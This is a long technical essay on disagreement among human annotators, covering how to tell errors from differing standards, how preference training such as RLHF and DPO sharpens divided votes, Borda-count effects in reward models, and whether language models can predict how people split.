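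They also tested whether people disagreed because they lacked information. Raters judged pairs of single words, then sentences containing the words, then the same sentences within a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers suggest that people share default interpretations of bare words, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret differently. They call the experiment exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to read. Still, it shows that disagreement can grow when people have more information, which one wouldn't expect if missing information were the only cause.

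*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) gives a counterexample to the inference that persistent disagreement means no single label is correct. Its crowd workers also disagreed about what follows from a sentence, but according to the paper, usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to workers' difficulty imagining a different scenario, and concludes that training on their disagreements would be a mistake in this case.

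### Asking the same people again

Asking people the same question twice helps separate slips from settled views. Suppose 70% of people get 17 × 24 right and 30% give the same wrong answer. If everyone has a 30% chance of making that slip each time, then a month later each person's new answer will match their old one only 58% of the time. If instead 30% of people have learned a wrong rule, nearly everyone will repeat their earlier answer.

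Annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study repeated their own answers 93% of the time. If each had a fixed view of every comment and slipped at random, they would have slipped in about 4% of their answers, and two people with identical views would disagree about 7% of the time. But the two Moroccan annotators called 33% and 55% of the comments sexist, so they must have disagreed on at least 22%. Random slips can't explain that much disagreement, unless people repeated their answers only because they remembered them.

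Asking an annotator the same question again can't show whether they hold a false belief or apply a different standard, because both can produce stable answers. Somebody who thinks Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, will probably still think so next month.

### Showing people the reasons

A more informative test is to show annotators the reasons for each label and see whether they stand by their own. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Four trained annotators decided whether each statement was definitely correct given its context, definitely incorrect, or neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one they chose. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made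 sense for its label.

In one example, the context says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement "definitely incorrect", explaining that the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. She later rejected her own explanation, presumably because the lowest price doesn't limit the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

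Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who chose it later rejected their own explanation for it. The table also shows a stricter filter, which keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it.

| | Before review | Kept by the person who wrote it | Accepted by most of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
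| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, so most of the disagreement survived, but a seventh of the distinct labels were errors by their own standards. The rise in alpha to 0.69 is partly to be expected, because removing explanations that others reject naturally leaves labels that people agree on.

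The experiment also found that vote counts are a weak guide to which labels are errors. The researchers ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 lowest-ranked labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. When they instead ranked labels by how few of the other three annotators accepted the explanations, 47 of the lowest 100 were errors. Three people who had read the reasons therefore identified errors better than a hundred votes did, but the other 53 labels were still defended by the annotators who had chosen them.

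A withdrawal can be hard to interpret. The annotators saw other people's reasons while reconsidering their own, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds without seeing those reasons. They also judged whether an explanation made sense, which is less demanding than saying they would choose the label again. And people can reject a good reason or defend a bad one. A withdrawal is good evidence that the annotator made a mistake by their own standards, but standing by a label is weaker evidence that the label is right.

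### Discussion and independent checks

In ordinary annotation projects, people who disagree often discuss an item until they settle on one label, and the labels they abandon count as errors. This procedure assumes from the start that each item has a single answer. A junior annotator who gives in to a senior one looks the same in the records as one who spots her own mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the annotators' names and didn't require agreement, partly to avoid such pressure. Their results are therefore evidence about the effect of reasons rather than the effect of discussion.

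Kölbel discusses Huw Price's argument that people discuss their disagreements because they assume somebody must be wrong, and that discussion is valuable because it pools what they know. Kölbel thinks this assumption doesn't hold for matters of taste, but he allows for error even there. In one of his examples, two people disagree about which of two film stars was prettier, and if one of them has forgotten what an actress looked like, a conversation or a photograph may change his mind. So a discussion that ends in agreement doesn't prove that the question was factual. Private records of annotators' labels before and after discussion, and of what changed their minds, would be more informative. A change prompted by new evidence about the item would be a stronger sign of a factual question than one prompted by deference to a colleague.

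An independent check is the strongest test because it gets the answer from something other than the votes. To check 17 × 24, one can subtract 17 from 17 × 25 = 425. A biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is malignant, and an atlas can confirm a state capital. If rudeness is response-dependent, the nearest equivalent is to show the full conversation to new, well-informed readers, but this check is weaker because somebody has to decide which readers count as well informed. The lack of a check doesn't prove that no fact exists, since skin lesions were malignant or benign before anyone could do a biopsy.

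### One truth for everybody or one for each annotator

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to answer the question statistically. They treat labeling as a measurement and divide the error in a label into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of item j, ρᵢ is annotator i's stable tendency to err, and σᵢⱼₜ is the effect of the situation on occasion t. In the multiplication example, 17 × 24 is harder than 2 × 2, some people never learned to carry, and anyone can be tired on a given occasion. The model adds these terms on the log-odds scale and converts the sum into a probability of error.

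This version assumes that each item has one true label, μⱼ. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a truth of her own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The added term, δᵢⱼ, is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets item j. An annotator's label is then a mistake only if it doesn't match her own interpretation.

They applied both versions to the VariErr data. Under the shared truth, an item's correct label was the one whose explanations received the most approvals, and any other label was an error. Under individual truths, a label was an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected her own explanation. They also recorded whether an item was ambiguous, meaning that at least one annotator had accepted an explanation for each of two or more labels.

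| | Shared truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between items (log-odds) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation between annotators (log-odds) | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Odds ratio for errors on ambiguous items | 9.05 | 0.68 |
| 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio | 7.31–11.20 | 0.50–0.92 |

In the fitted models, ambiguity raises a typical annotator's probability of error from about 6% to 35% if all annotators share one truth, but lowers it from about 8% to 6% if each annotator has their own. Sentence length, shared vocabulary and other features of the text explained very little. Chew and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that annotators found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better.

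The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judgments define both the ambiguity and the errors. Suppose four people label three items:

| Labels and later judgments | Ambiguous? | Errors under shared truth | Errors under individual truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four choose "neither" and stand by it | No | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Three choose "neither", one chooses "correct", and all stand by their choices | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
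| The same, but the dissenter rejects her own reason and so does everyone else | No | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Under the shared truth, the error rate is 25% on the ambiguous item and 12.5% on the other two. Under individual truths, it is zero on the ambiguous item and 12.5% on the others. The ambiguous item has the higher error rate under the shared truth and the lower one under individual truths because a dissenter who stands by her label makes the item ambiguous, while one who withdraws it may not. The pattern would be the same if the items were multiplication problems and the dissenter had miscalculated. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations and that it may not cause errors, but they still treat the reversal as evidence for individual truths.

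The data don't measure the effect of the situation, σᵢⱼₜ, very well either, because nobody labeled an item twice. Chew and colleagues coded each label twice, once by comparing it with the consensus and once by also considering its explanation, and treated the two codings as separate trials. The small variation between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.22, therefore reflects two definitions of error, not tiredness or distraction.

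They also propose testing this directly by looking at who accepts whose explanations. If the task has a shared truth, most of the variance should come from the items. If it has individual truths, the variance between writers (the people who wrote the labels) and between writer-judge pairs should be much larger than the variance between items. The measured variances were 0.94 for items, 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 1.16 for judges, which fits neither description. The judges varied slightly more than the items did, but a judge who rejects many explanations may just be strict, and there were only four judges. Annotators also judged their own explanations, so part of the variance between pairs may come from how people treat their own work.

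Chew and colleagues describe their method as giving evidence, not proof, of differing interpretations. Two annotators might consistently accept each other's reasons because they share a bad habit, or because they are both experts and the other annotators are novices. The decomposition can show whether disagreement follows the items or the people, but not whether the people who differ are mistaken.

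### Which combinations carry weight

The tests are more useful together. The table shows what one would expect from four different causes of a 70/30 split, in idealized form:

| Cause | More votes from the same pool | Same people asked again | People see the reasons | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips in 17 × 24 | 70/30 | Many answers change | People withdraw 398 | A second calculation |
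| A false belief about a state capital | 70/30 | Answers repeat | People withdraw if they accept the evidence | An atlas |
| Missed sarcasm in a comment | 70/30 | Answers mostly repeat | People withdraw "not rude" | The writer's intention |
| Different standards of rudeness | 70/30 | Answers repeat | People keep their answers | None |

Collecting more votes gives the same result in every row, so a split that persists in a larger sample doesn't reveal its cause. Consensus doesn't show whether a fact lies behind the votes either, because a whole panel can share an error, as many people do about Philadelphia, or a taste. If ten people all find chocolate ice cream delicious, an eleventh who disagrees isn't mistaken.

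If people repeat their answers and keep them after reading the other side's reasons, slips and missed information are unlikely to explain the disagreement. That leaves false beliefs and different standards, and asking what each side thinks of the other's reasons helps to distinguish them. Someone who is sure the answer is 408 won't accept any working that leads to 398, but someone who finds a comment harmless may accept that another person could take offense. When people keep their own labels but find the opposing reasons sensible, that is fairly strong evidence of different standards.

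The direction of the changes also matters. If reasons persuade people to switch from 398 to 408 but rarely from 408 to 398, the most likely explanation is that the reasons for 408 are better. In the VariErr data, annotators withdrew 16% of their explanations for "definitely correct" and 18% of those for "definitely incorrect", but only 6% of those for "neither". This suggests that some of the disagreement came from people reading too much into a sentence and later noticing their mistake. A one-way shift is weaker evidence when people know who gave which reason, because they may be following the most respected person in the group.

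An independent check outweighs all of these tests. Without one, the other tests can give evidence for or against a question having a correct answer, but a realist can always maintain that one side of a stable, well-informed dispute is wrong.

For the rude comment, a developer could ask the ten annotators again after a month, then show them the whole conversation and everyone's reasons. Suppose all ten repeat their answers, but one of the three who said "not rude" then realizes she had missed the sarcasm, which makes the vote eight to two. The other two understood the sarcasm from the start and can see why others might take offense, but they still think it is an acceptable way to talk. The original 0.7 therefore reflected both one person's mistake and what is probably a difference in standards.

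## What preference training does to a divided vote

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. As with single labels, its best prediction matches the mix of what those writers wrote. A developer who samples many answers to 17 × 24 from such a model gets 398 about three times in ten.

The mixture is over whole answers. Suppose 70% of writers would call the comment rude in a formal style, and 30% would call it harmless in a casual style. Before the first word, the probability that the answer will call the comment harmless is 0.3. After a casual opening, it should be 1, because only the writers who call the comment harmless begin that way. Each sampled answer therefore reads as if one person wrote it, and the split appears only across many samples.

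Developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The scores can accurately reflect a divided vote, but training the model to maximize them can make it almost always give the answer that a narrow majority preferred.

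### The loss on a comparison

The second network is a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, r. Developers usually assume a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the annotator chose a, the loss is −ln σ(r(a) − r(b)). This is cross-entropy for a classifier with two classes, "prefers a" and "prefers b", so the earlier derivation applies. If 60% of annotators prefer a, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, which requires

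r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The reward difference preserves the split, since σ(0.405) is 0.6, but it doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. It is 0.405 whether 60% of annotators firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b, or all of them find the answers nearly equal and each picks a six times in ten. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons.

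Near-ties seem to be common. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and hired members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers, with "same quality" as an option. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner. If annotators had to choose a winner every time, many such ties would become divided votes.

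### From 60/40 to 98/2

The developer next trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. If only two answers are possible, q is the new probability of a, and q₀ is the starting probability, training maximizes

0.405q − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

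Setting the slope to zero gives the new odds on a:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp(0.405/β)

From equal starting odds, the final odds are 1.5 to one at β = 1, which matches the annotators' 60/40 split. At β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. The table gives the probability of a for other splits, also from equal starting odds.

| Annotators who prefer a | Reward difference | Probability of a, β = 1 | Probability of a, β = 0.5 | Probability of a, β = 0.1 |
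|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Cross-entropy doesn't cause this sharpening. Without the penalty, the objective is 0.405q, which is highest at q = 1. The maximum is at q = 1 for any other majority too, however small. Only the penalty keeps the minority answer's probability above zero, and the penalty's weight doesn't depend on the size of the minority.

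Even β = 1 preserves the split only if the starting model gives both answers equal odds. If the writers of the training text also divided 60/40, the starting model already favors *a* by 1.5 to one, and preference training multiplies those odds by another 1.5. The trained model then gives *a* 69% of the time, because the same division of opinion has counted twice.

The formula accounts for the size of the majority but not for why people disagreed. The sharpening is useful for a multiplication. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.7, and 70% of annotators prefer it to 398. At β = 0.1, the trained model would answer 398 only about once in 11,000 attempts. But if two thirds of annotators prefer "Philadelphia" to the correct answer, "Harrisburg", as the capital of Pennsylvania, the same training from equal odds favors Philadelphia by 1,024 to one. On the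 rude comment, it would turn a 70/30 split into a 99.98% probability of one verdict.

These figures are for perfect optimization, and training that stops early changes the model less. They also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in their setup. With two answers, a developer who knows β can in principle undo the sharpening, or can read the 60% from the reward model. With three or more answers, the reward model's estimate of the votes can itself be wrong.

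### A voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others.

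The reason lies in the slope of the loss. At the minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer must equal the number it actually gets. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total is higher, and therefore its actual total is too. (The theorem adds a small penalty on large rewards so that a minimum always exists.)

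Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time. It assigns one reward to each answer, and three rewards have only two independent differences, so it can't match all three percentages. Cross-entropy would still give the right shares if the network had a separate output for each pair. A model optimized against these rewards at β = 0.1, from equal starting odds, produces B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

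The ranking of A and B also depends on C, which is nobody's favorite. A would have the higher reward if annotators compared only A and B, or if they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A developer's choice of which answers to show can therefore reverse the result, as can the choice of annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who like A best could claim to rank C above B. That lowers B's Borda count to 0.40 and raises C's to 0.50, so A wins with 0.60.

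Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda count. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's reason for caution about the comparison with elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes while developers collect the data.

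Preferring B isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average value is then 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. Now suppose the 60% value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 40% at 0.8, 1 and 0.9. The average is then 0.46 for B and 0.92 for A. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so if annotators always choose the answer they value more, their comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

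They do give conditions under which Borda count gets that order right. Roughly, the differences between annotators must act like independent random noise with the same spread for every answer. In their own example, which violates this condition, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Omitting the grant helps the majority slightly and harms the minority badly, but each annotator's comparison counts equally.

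### How bad the average outcome can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. They give every user a value between 0 and 1 for each answer and assume that a user prefers a to b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))), where u(a) is the value of answer a to that user. (They write β for k, but this β is not the penalty weight.) Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value a training method achieves.

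This randomness in people's choices is helpful because the stronger a user's preference, the more consistently they choose the answer they prefer. At k = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99% of the time, while a user with a gap of 0.1 does so 62% of the time. But the relation between value and choice is curved, so averaging choices over many users still loses some information. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 at k = 5 for some population, which means no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average value.

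When training doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion for large k is at least about k, twice the unavoidable minimum. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k, and if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, no function of k bounds it.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum of about k/2 with or without the limit on departures. It treats training as a game between two models and looks for one that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons. In the example with three answers, it selects A. These are worst-case guarantees about average satisfaction, so they don't show how much users lose in practice. With only two answers and a 60/40 vote, Nash learning without the limit gives the majority's answer every time, so it doesn't preserve the split either.

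### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when a beats b is

−ln Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution indicates an answer that some annotators like and others dislike. The spread isn't meant to shrink with more data, unlike uncertainty about the split.

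This version can fit all three percentages in the example almost exactly. It needs a very wide distribution for A, with a slightly higher mean relative to that width, and narrow distributions for B and C. A developer who then maximizes the mean reward gets A, while one who avoids answers that some people strongly dislike gets B. But comparisons on a single pair determine only the ratio inside Φ, so a small difference in means with a small spread fits a 60/40 vote as well as a large difference with a large spread. The method has to infer the spread from the pattern across many answers.

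The researchers tested the idea on a data set in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They withheld the criterion from the reward models. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make chatbots give harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values.

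| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

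Learning a distribution made results slightly worse by default and helped only when the researchers used its lower end. The method did detect the hidden criterion. The text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward for the two mean-and-spread models trained on one criterion each, but 53% for the model trained on both. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about annotators who follow the same instructions and disagree.

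Another approach models each annotator separately. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) train language models to imitate particular annotators' labels and explanations. Their version of preference optimization contrasts the target annotator's response with other valid responses to the same item. They found that prompting was unstable, fine-tuning on an annotator's past responses worked better, and their preference method worked best.

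### Can language models predict how people will divide?

A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer might still be able to report, when asked, that 40% of people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability after two kinds of training in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They used models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, each in an RLHF version and a DeepSeek-R1 version. The largest R1 model learned by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and the four smaller ones learned by imitating its output.

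Each model received the original annotation guidelines and predicted the share of annotators who would answer "yes". The five tasks were hate speech in Gab posts, three groups of emotions in Reddit posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. The table covers 200 items per task on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. It gives the gap between the predicted and actual shares, averaged over all tasks and model sizes.

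| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek-R1 family | 0.246 | 0.264 |

In matched comparisons on these items, the R1 models beat their RLHF counterparts only 18% of the time. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since asking the RLHF models to reason improved their predictions. In a sample of outputs from the largest models, Ni and colleagues found that R1 mostly assumed everybody would apply the guidelines the same way, while its RLHF counterpart considered people's different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with a single answer encourages R1's assumption. The study included no models trained only to predict text, so it compares two kinds of later training and can't show how much either one removed.

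None of these averages is good. On items selected this way, a constant guess of 50% can't miss by more than 0.167. The comparison favors the constant guess, because the models weren't told that the items were contested, but it shows how far they were from detecting an even split. A much smaller network that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human vote shares missed by 0.156. On a random sample of the chatbot comparisons, neither kind of model predicted disagreement well. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged between 0.10 and 0.18 for the language models and was at most 0.02 for the fine-tuned networks.

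Ni and colleagues also sampled each model ten times and counted the answers. On contested items, having the model state a share was more accurate than sampling in 98% of comparisons. But the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a perfect predictor would give the majority label all ten times. The result therefore doesn't show that sampled opinions are always a poor guide to the split.

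Models do better when they can learn from the annotators whose votes they predict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 15 teams predicted vote shares, individual annotators' answers or both. The baseline in the table always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better, and the scales differ between data sets.

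| Data set | Vote shares: best team | Vote shares: baseline | Individual answers: best team | Individual answers: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference (the VariErr items) | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

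The largest gains came on the paraphrase and inference data, where the same four people had labeled every item and explained their labels. The top three systems used those explanations. The irony data had 506 annotators, and only one team predicted their individual answers significantly better than the baseline did. That team's score for vote shares, 0.422, means it missed the share of "ironic" votes by about 21 percentage points. Some of that is sampling error, because each item had about five votes. Even a correct prediction of 70% would miss the share among five random annotators by 17 points on average.

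The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model its developers had further trained on more than 40 data sets in which annotators often disagreed. That extra training helped only on irony. Putting an annotator's earlier answers in the prompt helped much more, and demographic details added almost nothing. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict the answers of new annotators.

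Newer models give somewhat informative probabilities without any such examples. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label. They compared these with human votes using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is zero for identical distributions. On 3,575 news sentences with five votes each, the divergence was 0.130 for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 0.16 for the other two. Keeping only each model's top label roughly doubled it. On 2,235 online comments rated for hate speech, the divergence was between 0.178 and 0.280, and keeping only the top label raised it by less. A higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes among news sentences that a model classed as factual or as the writer's opinion, but not among those it classed as mixed. Wang and Li had switched off extended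 reasoning and didn't ask for vote shares, so the models might do better if asked for those directly.

Pooling different models is another way to imitate a panel. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same instructions that human annotators had received for an inference task and treated each output as one participant. They varied the sampling settings, the model's size and the model itself. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but their judgments and patterns of disagreement differed from people's. The models' explanations were also longer and much more alike in style. Models can therefore match human label distributions for different reasons, and Kulmizev and colleagues advise against simply replacing human annotators with them.

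Disagreement among models may still show a developer where to collect more human votes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds, across 14 studies, that models disagree with people mostly on texts that people disagree on, and disagree with one another much more on those texts. The paper takes this as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or instructions, but difficult questions with one correct answer could produce the same pattern.

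## When predicting a random annotator's answer is an acceptable target

Preference training builds the choice of answer into the language model. A developer can instead leave the predicted distribution unchanged and choose a read-out, a separate rule for turning the distribution into an answer or an action. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.7 can answer 408 every time, so some objections to learning from random annotators apply only to certain read-outs. Other objections apply to every read-out, because the person using the prediction needs information that the votes don't contain.

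Forecasters face the same choice. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a forecaster who must give a single number needs to know in advance how people will score it or which statistic they want, such as the mean. Her best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss under her predicted distribution, so it can change with the scoring rule even if the distribution stays the same.

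### Four read-outs for a 70/30 split

| Read-out | 17 × 24 | The rude comment |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the distribution | 408 in 70% of runs, 398 in 30% | "Rude" in 70% of runs, "not rude" in 30% |
| Take the most probable class | Always 408 | Always "rude" |
| Act above a threshold | Use 408 or have someone check it, depending on the costs | Hide or show the comment, depending on the costs |
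| Report the whole distribution | 70% of people answer 408 and 30% answer 398 | 70% of people say "rude" and 30% say "not rude" |

A sampled answer to the multiplication problem is wrong 30% of the time, as the annotators' answers are. For the comment, a sampled answer gives one person's view. This suits a researcher piloting a questionnaire who wants a hundred simulated respondents to split the way real ones would. But a user who sees only one sampled answer can't tell that another sample would differ from it 42% of the time.

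The most probable class is the correct output whenever the largest group of annotators is right. For the comment, reporting only that class leaves out the three in ten annotators who disagree.

Reporting the distribution keeps this information, provided the reader knows what the percentages represent. A language model's stated split may also differ from the split among its sampled answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training to make the two match more closely. On types of distribution that were new to the model, this training removed 36% of the mismatch, by the paper's measure. Methods without training, such as changing the sampling temperature, removed at most 19%.

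### A threshold set by costs

When some mistakes are worse than others, the most probable class can be the wrong choice. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the class with the lowest expected cost under the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a forum can hide the comment or show it. Hiding it from a reader who wouldn't have found it rude costs 4 units, and showing it to a reader who does find it rude costs 1. If 70% of readers would find it rude, the expected costs per reader are

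hide: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2  show: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

The forum should show the comment, although most readers would call it rude. Hiding a comment has the lower expected penalty only when p > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.8. If the two penalties were swapped, the threshold would be 0.2 and the forum should hide the comment.

The commenting software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* also has a default threshold of 0.8. It uses scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text. If a comment scores above the threshold, the software warns the writer and lets them revise it. If the new version still scores too high, the software withholds it until a moderator decides.

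The same costs can apply to the multiplication. Suppose a program either enters 408 on an invoice or sends it to a clerk. Entering a wrong product costs 4 units and having the clerk check a right one costs 1, so the program should enter 408 if the probability that it is correct exceeds 0.8. The program would send 408 to the clerk if it used the vote share, 0.7, but would enter it if it used 0.967, the probability that follows from independent errors. Only the second number estimates whether 408 is the product, which determines the cost here. On the forum, the outcome depends on what a reader thinks, so the vote share is the relevant number there.

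This calculation works even if the forum's 0.7 is an average over some comments that 90% of readers would find rude and others that 50% would. Showing all of them still gives the lowest average penalty for a developer who can't tell the two kinds apart. If she could, she would hide the 90% comments and show the 50% ones, and the average penalty would fall from 0.70 to 0.45.

### How a model can outperform everyone it learned from

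On questions with right answers, changing how an answer is chosen from a model's predicted distribution can make the model better than any of its annotators. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens. In its setup, each training answer comes from one of several experts, picked at random. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing cross-entropy teaches the model the average of the experts' distributions. If the model samples from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

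Sampling at a low temperature can raise the score because it favors the most probable answers. At a temperature of 0.1, a 70/30 split becomes 99.98 to 0.02. Preference training that starts from equal odds with β = 0.1 sharpens the split by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat every expert.

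A single expert may know the answers but sometimes pick one at random. If she picks at random from ten options 90% of the time, she gives the right answer 19% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time, so her most probable answer is still right every time.

In the second case, the experts know different subjects. Suppose each of three experts knows one subject and guesses among ten options on the other two. On a test that covers the subjects equally, each expert gets 40%. For any one question, the average of their distributions gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer about 0.07. Sampling from this average also gets 40%, but taking the most probable answer gets 100%, because the right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong answer, even if it has no majority.

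Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, not the board or the rules. The researchers rated each network from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

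For the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its average estimated chance of winning rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, mostly because of large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often move sensibly but blunder at different moments, so a blunder is rarely the most common choice.

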